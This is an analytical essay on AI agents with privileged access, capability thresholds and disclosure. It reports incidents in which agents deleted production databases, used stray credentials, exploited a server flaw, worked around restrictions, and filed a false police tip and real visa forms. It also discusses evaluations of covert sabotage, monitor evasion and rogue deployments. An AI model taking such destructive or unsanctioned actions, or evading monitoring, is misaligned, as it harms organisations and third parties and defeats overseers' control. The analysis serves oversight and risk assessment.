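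Developers already rely on agents for work of this kind. Charnock and colleagues note that OpenAI's researchers used its coding agent Codex to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic employees went from intervening an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

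The possible damage is large even when it stays within the company. In a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods, the small units that run the company's software. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of AI processors. In another session, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode, the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic, stopped both attempts. Anthropic chose these examples to show that auto mode works, so they show what its agents had the access to do, but not how often such actions occur or get past auto mode.

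Outsiders can see little of this, and existing laws and codes don't specify what developers must disclose about it, a gap that a later section covers. Charnock and colleagues propose disclosures in four categories:

| Category | Examples of what developers would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on tests relevant to AI research |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do; whether they run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days |
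| Safety measures | What monitoring exists; how the company has tested whether a model can fool it |
| Governance | Which uses are prohibited; which employees can use the models; how the company reviews its rules |

They would start with four items that they think bring the most benefit for the least burden. Developers would disclose which worrying behaviours they monitor and how they plan to respond, where internal models' abilities differ from those of public models, and what safety measures are in place. They would also disclose what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly.

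Detailed reports could help competitors or expose weaknesses in a company's monitoring, so Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. Verification is a harder problem, because outsiders can't confirm a report without seeing the systems. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead. That may be too optimistic, since they also accept that an honest report could lead a regulator to find a company's practices inadequate.

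Outside testing can help. David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have also given METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment.

The proposed disclosures would cover which employees can use a model and which uses are prohibited, but not which systems the model can reach or which credentials it holds. A company could make every disclosure accurately and still omit a stored key that gives an agent control of the company's backups.

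### An access record for one agent

A one-page record for each agent can fill that gap. The example below is for a fictional coding agent that fixes bugs and proposes code changes at a company selling appointment software to 400 dental clinics. The middle column shows what the team believes it set up, and the last shows what an assessor found by checking the agent's accounts, files and settings.

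| Item | What the team intended | What the assessor found |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials held | Its own account, with write access to one code repository | Also a developer's login on her laptop, and a key to the live database saved in a file there |
| Actions that need approval | Adding changes to the main code; any command on a live system | Only adding changes to the main code, because the developer approved all Python commands in advance |
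| Actions that cannot be undone | None | Deleting the live database together with its backups; sending messages to clinics; publishing code or patient data |
| Other systems reachable | A test server | The live database for all 400 clinics, and the cloud account that stores the backups |
| Who reviews the logs | The security team, weekly | Nobody regularly; database logs show only the shared key, and the agent can edit the log on the laptop |

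Going by the team's description, this agent would have to escalate its privileges, or get a harmful change past a reviewer, before it could do serious harm. But given what the assessor found, it only has to find the key and run a command that deletes the database. A fairly weak model could do that by accident while trying to clear out old test data. The deletion would also affect 400 other businesses, much as the Akhters' deletions affected many federal agencies.

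The row on irreversible actions needs the most care because some of its entries depend on what else the agent can access. Deleting the database is permanent here only because the agent can also access the backups. Publishing patient data would be irreversible even without that access.

The team could fix most of this without changing the model. It could remove the database key from the laptop, put the backups under an account that the agent can't reach, and run the agent under its own login on a separate machine. It could also send the logs somewhere that the agent has no permission to edit, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend. The agent would then have to be much more capable to destroy the clinics' data. Its remaining way to affect the live system would be to propose a harmful change to the code and get it past the person who reviews its work.

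## Learning from AI agents that damaged systems they had access to

A real incident closely resembles the example of the forgotten key on the fictional agent's laptop. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, found a stored key and used it to delete the company's live database. Serious harm in this section again means loss to one organisation, although PocketOS's customers suffered too.

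### A deleted database at PocketOS

The agent was Cursor, a widely used coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, where the company tests changes before they go live. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. He posted it on Saturday 25 April and wrote that the deletion happened on Friday afternoon, which was 24 April.

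Crane did not know that the agent could delete live data. A file unrelated to the task held a token, a stored key for an account at Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, without knowing that it could also delete storage, including the storage behind the live system.

When the agent came across credentials that didn't match, it looked for a token, found one and used it to delete a storage volume. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the production database and the backups that PocketOS was relying on.

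The newest backup Crane could restore himself was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

PocketOS got its data back about two days after the deletion. Railway keeps a second set of backups off-site for disasters, and its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team restored the data within 30 minutes of his connecting with Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway wrote that the customer had all its data again, and *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) described the recovery as apparently complete.

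Many people still know the version in Crane's post, which he wrote before the data was recovered. The OECD incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, whose text is AI-generated, lists "significant data loss" and doesn't mention the recovery. Anyone who estimates losses from such entries should check what happened afterwards.

Crane argues that Cursor advertised protections that failed, and that Railway let one key delete everything without confirmation. Cooper blames a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token, and an old route into Railway's systems that lacked the usual delay on deletions. Railway's account, Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, disputes Crane's claim that customers couldn't create narrower tokens. They could, but Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create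 a token gave it more access than the work required.

Others blame PocketOS. The Daily WTF, a site that collects stories of software failures, argues that tools do offer protections, such as requiring human approval for each action, and that teams like this one turn them off. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time of the recovery.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the model wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked. This is weak evidence of what happened inside the model, though many readers took it as a confession. A language model can produce a plausible reason for an action whether or not that reason played any part in it.

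### An outage involving Amazon's Kiro

Four months earlier, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud division, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers used. Four people familiar with the matter described the incident to the Financial Times, and The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account.

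According to these people, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions as the engineer. A second person would normally have had to approve such changes, but nobody did. Kiro deleted the environment it was working on in order to rebuild it, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

The outage affected Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. AWS has 39 regions worldwide. Amazon called the disruption extremely limited, denied any effect on storage or databases, and said it had received no customer inquiries about it.

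Amazon attributes the outage to an engineer who had broader permissions than expected, calling it "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", as quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026). It also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that AI tools were involved only by coincidence. A senior AWS employee, however, told the Financial Times that outages like this one were small but "entirely foreseeable". Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff more training.

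The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which reportedly involved another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon said the claim that this incident affected AWS was entirely false, but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So a second incident did happen, and the dispute is mainly about which part of the company it affected.

In March 2026, Amazon published another correction, this time about outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of them had involved AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's account, the tool caused damage only through the engineer's reliance on its advice, so a record of the tool's permissions would not have revealed this risk.

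### Claude's unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different set of cases in which Claude models had taken actions on other organisations' websites during tests and internal work. The models had access to the open internet but no special rights on most of the sites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the behaviour into four categories: using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around a restriction to reach data, and getting around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

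The best-documented case is a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page described an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and had a form for the public to send tips to the police. On 18 July, Claude submitted a message suggesting that it had seen someone matching a description near the scene, although the page contained no description of a suspect.

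Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit forms in general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude had the same access as any member of the public and needed only to fill in a text box to send the tip.

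The immediate damage was small. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police found the message marked as spam in the website's records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, a delay the department called unacceptable. If the tip had reached a detective, the police could have wasted time on it for more than two months before learning where it came from.

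In the other form case, which involved more submissions, Claude sent forms to a government website when it should have stopped before the final step. Anthropic did not name the site, but *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) identifies the forms as 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, sent in May and August after practice versions of the site failed to load.

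Anthropic considers the real-world impact of all these cases minimal. It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It thinks the false tip was probably example content, not an attempt to mislead anyone. In response to these cases, the company has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models and moving internal agents to infrastructure with stronger containment.

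Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the company whose models were responsible.

### Other reported cases

Three more incidents from 2026 seem to fit the PocketOS pattern, though the evidence for each is weaker. In July, Antipov (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it (*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). Backups saved only part of the data. Antipov treats the incident as a lesson about the harm that unrestricted access rights can cause.

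In September, Anthropic's Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. At more than 450 files a second, the deletion was too fast for someone watching the screen to save many of them.

In October, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped the finished edit of a Swedish reality series weeks before its release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. The broadcaster postponed the premiere, and TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* put the loss at "hundreds of days" of work. If those reports are right, this loss was more lasting than the one at PocketOS, although the agent did much the same thing.

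### How much ability the damage required

None of the agents that deleted data needed to hack anything. The PocketOS agent had to search some files, recognise a token and send a valid request to Railway, all of which are ordinary parts of programming. Kiro used permissions that its engineer already had. A threshold based only on skill in breaking into networks would not have covered either incident.

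In one of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a tool it needed on a university's server, found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run commands there. This took some security skill, even though Anthropic calls the flaw basic. The model also started with no authorised access to the part of the system it ended up controlling. Submitting the false tip on a form open to everyone took no such skill, and a much weaker model did it.

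These incidents don't show how capable a model must be to cause such damage. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the best models available when it deleted PocketOS's database. A weaker model might have failed to find the token, or made the same mistake more often. To find out, someone would have to give models of different strengths the same task and the same stray token in a safe copy of the system.

The agent's access limited how much data could be lost, but did not determine how much was lost. According to Railway, PocketOS's token covered the whole account, so the agent could probably have deleted more than one volume. The data survived only because Railway had off-site copies that the agent could not destroy, even with the token. Without those copies, PocketOS would have been in much the same position as the defence manufacturer whose administrator held the only backups.

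Nobody can stop a nine-second deletion after it starts. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours so that customers could reverse them, but the agent used a route that had no delay. Railway has since added the same delay to that route, which should help against any rash deletion by a person or a model.

### Was it user error or AI error?

In the two main cases, the damage seems to have required both an access problem and an AI problem, although Amazon's distinction between them suggests that only one can be the cause. The agent at PocketOS would have failed to delete the database if the company's token had worked only for web domains, and it would not have used the token if it had stopped and asked about the mismatched credentials.

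The parties also have reasons to stress one cause over the other. Amazon sells Kiro and blames the permissions. Railway, which designed the permissions at PocketOS, emphasises the rogue agent, although it also admits flaws in its own design. Crane chose both products and mostly blames the companies that made them. Each may be describing a real cause, but their emphasis isn't strong evidence of how much that cause mattered.

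The companies' repairs are more informative. Railway delayed deletions, Amazon required a second reviewer, and Anthropic disconnected its tests from the internet. Each company changed what agents could reach or how closely people checked them, and only Anthropic also announced changes to a model's training. An organisation can usually narrow a permission in an afternoon, but it has to wait for a developer to produce a more careful model.

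Amazon also argues, correctly, that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same incident. In October 2025, a bug in ordinary automation software caused a 15-hour AWS outage that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and other services, according to Engadget. That outage was far more serious than the Kiro incident. The Akhter case shows that people can do similar damage by hand.

But if a person, a script and an AI agent can all cause the same loss with the same permissions, then the permissions largely determine how bad the loss can be. So the objection is a reason to consider access when setting a threshold.

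The objection also overlooks differences in how scripts, people and agents use their access. An ordinary script uses the credentials its author gave it, in the order its author specified. A deployment script at PocketOS would not have searched unrelated files for another key when the first one failed. The token was therefore safe from existing scripts but dangerous once an agent could read it. Abdelwahab adds that a person generally knows why they are running a command and tends to stop after a mistake, whereas an agent may continue and make things worse. That seems plausible, but Railway has an interest in the comparison, and people under pressure also make their mistakes worse.

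Whether agents make destructive mistakes more often than people is a separate question. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. To test this, Amazon would have to compare agents and engineers on similar tasks with similar permissions. It presumably has much of the data, since Engadget reports that its leadership set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro and closely tracked adoption. The rate of destructive mistakes will depend on the model. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one set of coding tests in which that model had destructive rates of 18–25% and Claude Opus 4.6, the model used at PocketOS, had rates of 40–48%. The testers had supplied some of each model's output in advance, so these figures are weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use.

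An engineer and an agent with the same error rate per command could still cause very different numbers of incidents. Suppose each makes one destructive mistake per 100,000 commands. An engineer who runs 100 commands a day would make one about every four working years, while an agent that runs 5,000 a day would make one every 20 days.

### The missing count of ordinary sessions

A collection of incidents can't provide that error rate, because nobody publishes a matching count of sessions in which nothing went wrong. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases of agents causing damage with no attacker involved. The rate would be about 1 in 5,000 if those cases came from a million sessions, and about 1 in 5 million if they came from a billion. Cyera sells products for controlling agents, so it has a reason to look hard for cases.

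Counts of these incidents have the same selection problem as the human cases, because a company that quietly restored its database from a good backup would probably not be included. The PocketOS deletion became famous because its founder wrote a long post that drew more than 6.8 million views. The Kiro outage became public because employees spoke to a newspaper two months later.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides one of the few large published denominators. It covers the security tests, mentioned earlier, in which Claude models reached real systems. Because that access was unauthorised, the results don't estimate how often a trusted agent does damage, but they still illustrate how much the choice of denominator matters.

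| Transcripts counted | Serious incidents found | Implied rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,000 from security tests in which Claude might have had internet access | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 9.2 million that a first scan flagged for closer review | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| 481 million from many kinds of test and training | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 2,500 times the lowest, although the incidents are almost the same. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no way to reach a real system, so including them makes the rate look reassuringly small. The most useful denominator for an assessor is the number of sessions in which the agent could have done the damage in question.

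The number of incidents also depends on how an incident is defined. Anthropic's wide search found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Less than three weeks after publishing that result, the company discovered the false police tip, which it considers much less severe. A count of every unwanted action would be higher, perhaps by a lot.

A low rate per response can also hide a much higher rate per session. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Anthropic's monitoring found Claude Mythos Preview circumventing restrictions in under 0.01% of completions (single model responses). A long agent session may contain a hundred completions. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and the completions were independent, about 1% of such sessions would include at least one circumvention. Most of these might be harmless, but a company that runs thousands of long sessions a week could have tens of sessions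 with circumventions each week.

An organisation can estimate its agent's rate of destructive mistakes from its own logs. If the agent has completed n similar tasks without such a mistake, the rate is below roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 tasks without a destructive mistake. The estimate applies only while the model, the work and the permissions stay much the same. Even if PocketOS had a perfect record up to 23 April, it would have learned very little from that record about what the agent would do with that token.

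There is also no known case of an AI agent deliberately causing a catastrophe. The deletions described here look like mistakes, and none came near California's threshold for catastrophe. This record is some evidence of how current models tend to behave, but weak evidence of what they could do, because most of these agents had access only to one company's data or a public web form.

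## Identifying the abilities that access does not replace

Most of the incidents described so far each hurt a single organisation, and people usually noticed the damage quickly and repaired much of it. PocketOS had its data back in about two days, and the typical act of human sabotage cost an employer $20,000 or less. A catastrophe has to last, or spread faster than people can repair it. In this section, serious harm means a catastrophe, the largest of the three sizes of harm, although much of the evidence comes from losses at single organisations.

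This difference supports a strong case against lowering the capability threshold for every agent with privileged access. Companies give such access to a great many agents, and few of them could cause more than a week of expensive disruption. A threshold low enough to cover them all would require stronger safeguards almost everywhere, and it wouldn't help anyone identify the few positions from which an AI system could do lasting harm. Access supplies the means for one damaging action, but according to this argument, a saboteur must also know what matters in the organisation, plan over weeks or months, act reliably, and stay unnoticed until the damage is permanent to cause a catastrophe.

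### How people discovered insider sabotage

The human cases give this argument some support. In the 49 sabotage incidents that Keeney and colleagues studied, an irregularity in the data or systems helped reveal 63% and a system failure helped reveal 42%. Both played a part in 10%, so at least one of them helped reveal about 95% of the incidents. Customers, supervisors and other people outside the security team detected 71% of the incidents.

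In 76% of cases, the insiders took steps to conceal their identity, their actions or both. But only 45% tried to conceal what they had done, which matters more for lasting harm than concealing who did it. Investigators used system logs in identifying 70% of the perpetrators, but identifying someone afterwards doesn't restore any data. Beforehand, the insiders' planning was noticeable in 37% of cases, and in 31% someone else knew about their plans or activities.

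These figures have the selection problem described earlier. An insider who hid well enough would be missing from the sample, so the percentages can't show that most insider harm is discovered.

Discovery did not always limit the damage either. One laid-off developer defaced his former employer's website, and the investigation failed to identify him. About six weeks later he got back in and changed 4,000 pricing records. In another case, a demoted lead developer wiped the only copy of his company's source code from his laptop. The company knew what it had lost, but it took several months to recover the code from him and couldn't update its software in the meantime.

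### A loss that stayed hidden for five years

The clearest exception is the currency trader in the 2004 banking study, who hid more than $600 million in losses for about five years. According to Randazzo and colleagues, he altered data in his bank's trading systems so that he looked like one of its best traders, and collected large bonuses for several years. To reduce the risk of detection, he also kept changing the trading software he had written.

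Staying hidden for that long is difficult. Five years is about 1,250 working days. If the chance of discovery was the same every day, it had to be below about 1 in 1,800 for him to have an even chance of lasting that long. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds didn't need to hide.

However, the trader's skill was only part of the explanation. The bank's auditors became suspicious and raised their concerns with the supervisor they shared with him, but were told to stop in case he got frustrated and quit. His authority over the software, the weak checks and the bank's reliance on his apparent profits made concealment easier. An AI agent could be in a similar position if it can edit its own logs or writes the tests that people use to check its work. Access can therefore replace some of the ability to stay unnoticed, so an assessor shouldn't treat that ability as a fixed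 property of the model.

How harm is discovered also depends on the kind of harm. System failures or irregularities revealed only 26% of the banking cases, compared with about 95% of the sabotage cases. Most of the banking cases were fraud, which can leave every system running normally. Some of the harms that most worry AI developers would also leave systems running normally, such as an agent making a safety experiment come out slightly wrong.

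### What an agent still needs once it has access

The four abilities don't matter equally in every position, because an organisation can supply part of each without meaning to.

| Ability | Why lasting harm usually needs it | What can reduce the need for it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what matters | An organisation can replace most of its files and machines | A task that already concerns the critical system |
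| Planning over time | Backups and reviews defeat many single actions | A long project in which staff supply the goals and context |
| Acting reliably | One conspicuous mistake can end a long effort | Weak checking, which lets mistakes pass |
| Staying unnoticed | People can often repair damage that they notice in time | Damage that is permanent as soon as it happens |

The administrator who took the defence manufacturer's backups and then deleted its software had all four abilities. The PocketOS agent seems to have lacked even the first, since it said it had only guessed what the deletion would affect.

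Some direct evidence suggests that AI agents could start something harmful more easily than they could sustain it. In the joint assessment of agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI mentioned earlier, METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without the company's control, but couldn't make it highly robust (*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, 2026, as summarized by URIBurner, 2026). That finding is now nine months old, and it excluded indirect ways agents might undermine human control.

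### Ability, inclination and safeguards

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it cannot cause the harm, because it has no tendency to, or because safeguards would stop it. A model that truly lacks the ability is safe even if it has bad tendencies and monitoring is switched off. A model's tendencies can vary with the situation, and safeguards work only while someone operates them. Anthropic's published risk assessments use all three arguments and show how the balance between them has changed as models have improved.

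The first was a trial run on Claude Opus 4. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk that the model's own actions would contribute to a catastrophe as very low but not negligible. They were moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals, and moderately confident that it lacked the ability to reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. They didn't consider this sufficient, so they also examined the safeguards and each of the most likely routes to harm. METR and a separate team inside Anthropic both endorsed the risk rating but had doubts about some of the reasoning and evidence.

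By February 2026, the argument from ability was harder to make. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff, none thought Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Staff said the model still struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work by itself and to understand the organisation's priorities, skills close to the first two abilities in the table. But Anthropic called its conclusion more tenuous than for any earlier model. The survey concerned the automation of research, which is a separate risk from sabotage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

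Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) found no dangerous coherent goals and only limited misalignment in particular contexts. However, Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 was more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when testers told it to single-mindedly pursue a narrow objective. Anthropic considered serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in checking the models' actions.

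Claude Mythos Preview, in April, showed the difference between ability and inclination more clearly. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported that Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model so far and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Both can be true, because if a new model is half as likely to misbehave as the old one but could do three times as much damage, the expected harm rises by half.

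Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview assessed narrower abilities, including secret keeping and "careful and decisive action". In one set of tests, evaluators told models to complete a hidden side task while a monitor watched. *Covert Capabilities*, a page of notes on these evaluations, reports that Mythos Preview succeeded unnoticed about 4–5% of the time, compared with 0–3% for Opus 4.6. Three days after publishing the update, Anthropic clarified that it had stress-tested only one key component of its monitoring system.

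### What the August 2026 assessment depends on

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, a somewhat more capable model used only internally. The report first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. Its next three claims are mainly about the models' inclinations: known misalignment will probably do little harm, severe misalignment across many situations would probably have been noticed, and the expected harm from severe misalignment in particular contexts is low. In two more claims, Anthropic says its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases, but considers this only "somewhat likely" if severe misalignment were both widespread and unknown.

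| Assessment | Ability | Inclination | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 | Can't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected | No consistent dangerous goals | Very low |
| February 2026, Opus 4.6 | Weak at managing long, ambiguous work | No dangerous coherent goals | Very low |
| April 2026, Mythos Preview | More capable than earlier models | Best-aligned model so far | Higher than for earlier models |
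| August 2026, Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Probably lacks strong covert capabilities | Severe, widespread misalignment very unlikely | Low |

Anthropic has narrowed the ability it rules out. In 2025 it claimed that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage undetected. By August 2026 its main claim was that the models probably couldn't hide such sabotage. The rest of the argument now depends heavily on that claim, because a clean record is good evidence only if misbehaviour would have shown up in it.

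Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious tendency to do harm. If monitoring would reveal that tendency 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 1%. If the model can hide it well enough that monitoring would reveal it only half the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 5%. At a 10% detection rate, the chance stays at about 9%, and the company would have learned almost nothing from months of clean monitoring.

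In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a detailed critique of the August assessment, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the claim about covert abilities is probably true for now. He adds that Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail without it. The claim may already be weakening. In its September system card, Anthropic called Claude Mythos 5.1 one of the most capable models it had tested at completing covert side tasks. Anthropic's monitoring had found no long-term strategic deception or evasion of oversight by the model, but such a finding is less informative the better a model is at hiding what it does.

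New evidence about inclination also raised the risk rating. Anthropic moved its estimate from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In one test by AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The evaluators had asked the model to attack a simulated network, switched off its cyber safeguards and given it internet access, so this rate isn't an estimate of how often it would take such actions in ordinary use. Anthropic attributed this and similar incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model with those tendencies can cause damage without a long-term plan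 against its developer.

The safeguards have also had gaps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on about 133 million contractor chats over 11 months. Those filters address a different risk, but the lapse shows why an assessor needs evidence that a safeguard is running, as well as that it works in tests. Anthropic also took until August 2026 to find a January incident in which an early version of Opus 4.6 gained access to a real system.

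Outside checks offer partial reassurance. After its researcher tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR (2026) judged that defeating it would be very hard for current models, because the company could also monitor their planning. The August argument about misalignment has had less scrutiny. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against the underlying records. METR had much more data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

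### How copies, speed and reliance change the argument

People who argue against low thresholds mostly picture one saboteur with human limits. But a company can run thousands of copies of an agent at once, so even a plan that rarely works might succeed somewhere. Anthropic replies that repeated attempts also give its monitoring more chances to catch one, and that staff can then stop the others.

How quickly people respond determines which effect is larger. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of doing lasting damage and a 5% chance of alerting someone. If the first alert stops every copy, lasting damage comes before the alert only about 2% of the time. But if the agents make 1,000 attempts before anyone acts on an alert, the chance of lasting damage is about 63%. The risk is higher in the second case because the agents act faster than the people watching them, not because they are better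 at planning or hiding.

Like the earlier examples, this calculation treats the attempts as independent. That overstates the advantage of numbers, because copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses. Mowshowitz doubts Anthropic's argument for a different reason. He thinks the warning signs of a serious attempt might look much like the misbehaviour that developers already see and tolerate, so an alert might not lead anyone to stop the agents.

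Growing reliance can make up for weak planning in another way. An agent doesn't need to design a six-month project if its employer has already given it one, along with the goals, documents and next steps. In its February assessment, Anthropic contrasted heavily reviewed work with significant technical work that models carry out with very little human oversight. By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Reviewers may still check that code carefully, but as its volume grows, Anthropic will need more reviewers or each one will have to read more.

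Accidents need none of the four abilities. Mowshowitz points out that the August threat model leaves out innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, which the February assessment listed as a possible cause of serious harm. He argues that much of the harm in the events leading up to the Hugging Face intrusion was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's own training process. Anthropic has a reason to leave mistakes out, since an AI that makes an innocent mistake isn't trying to hide it, so people are more likely to notice and fix it. That reasoning fails when the damage is immediately irreversible, or when later work builds on the mistake before anyone finds it.

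An accidental catastrophe would still require an agent to be in an unusual position, where a single error could do lasting damage far beyond one organisation. None of the agents in the incidents described earlier is known to have been in such a position. This is a good reason not to lower the catastrophe threshold for every agent with privileged access, but it doesn't apply to positions where damage is immediately permanent, where agents act much faster than people can respond, or where nobody would notice the harm. An error that falls short of catastrophe could also still seriously harm a single company like the fictional dental software firm, whose agent could reach the backups as well as the live database.

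## Comparing how company frameworks and laws treat position

Few developer or government thresholds specifically cover the positions from which an AI system could do lasting harm. Most start with what a model can do for someone outside the company, and address its position later or not at all.

In this section, serious harm means a catastrophe as each text defines it, and the definitions differ widely. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That dollar figure is more than a hundred times the $1 billion in California's law.

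### Thresholds built around an outsider

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds among the elements they share. A typical threshold is defined by how much the model would help a particular actor cause a particular harm.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it. It reaches the higher one if a well-resourced team could use it in place of scarce experts to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top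 programmes. Without the model, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

"Without the model" means with access to only the best AI models of 2023. OpenAI's threshold for models that help novices with known biological or chemical threats uses a similar baseline, the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed year, a developer could compare each model only with the previous one and release a long series of small improvements, none of which looked significant.

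Neither of Anthropic's weapons thresholds mentions which systems the model can reach, which is reasonable because the model mainly supplies knowledge and someone else has to build the weapon. Anthropic applies the same logic to safeguards, recommending that developers make a strong argument that attackers won't become significantly more dangerous by using their products or by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Neither route covers an employee who already has an unfiltered version of the model.

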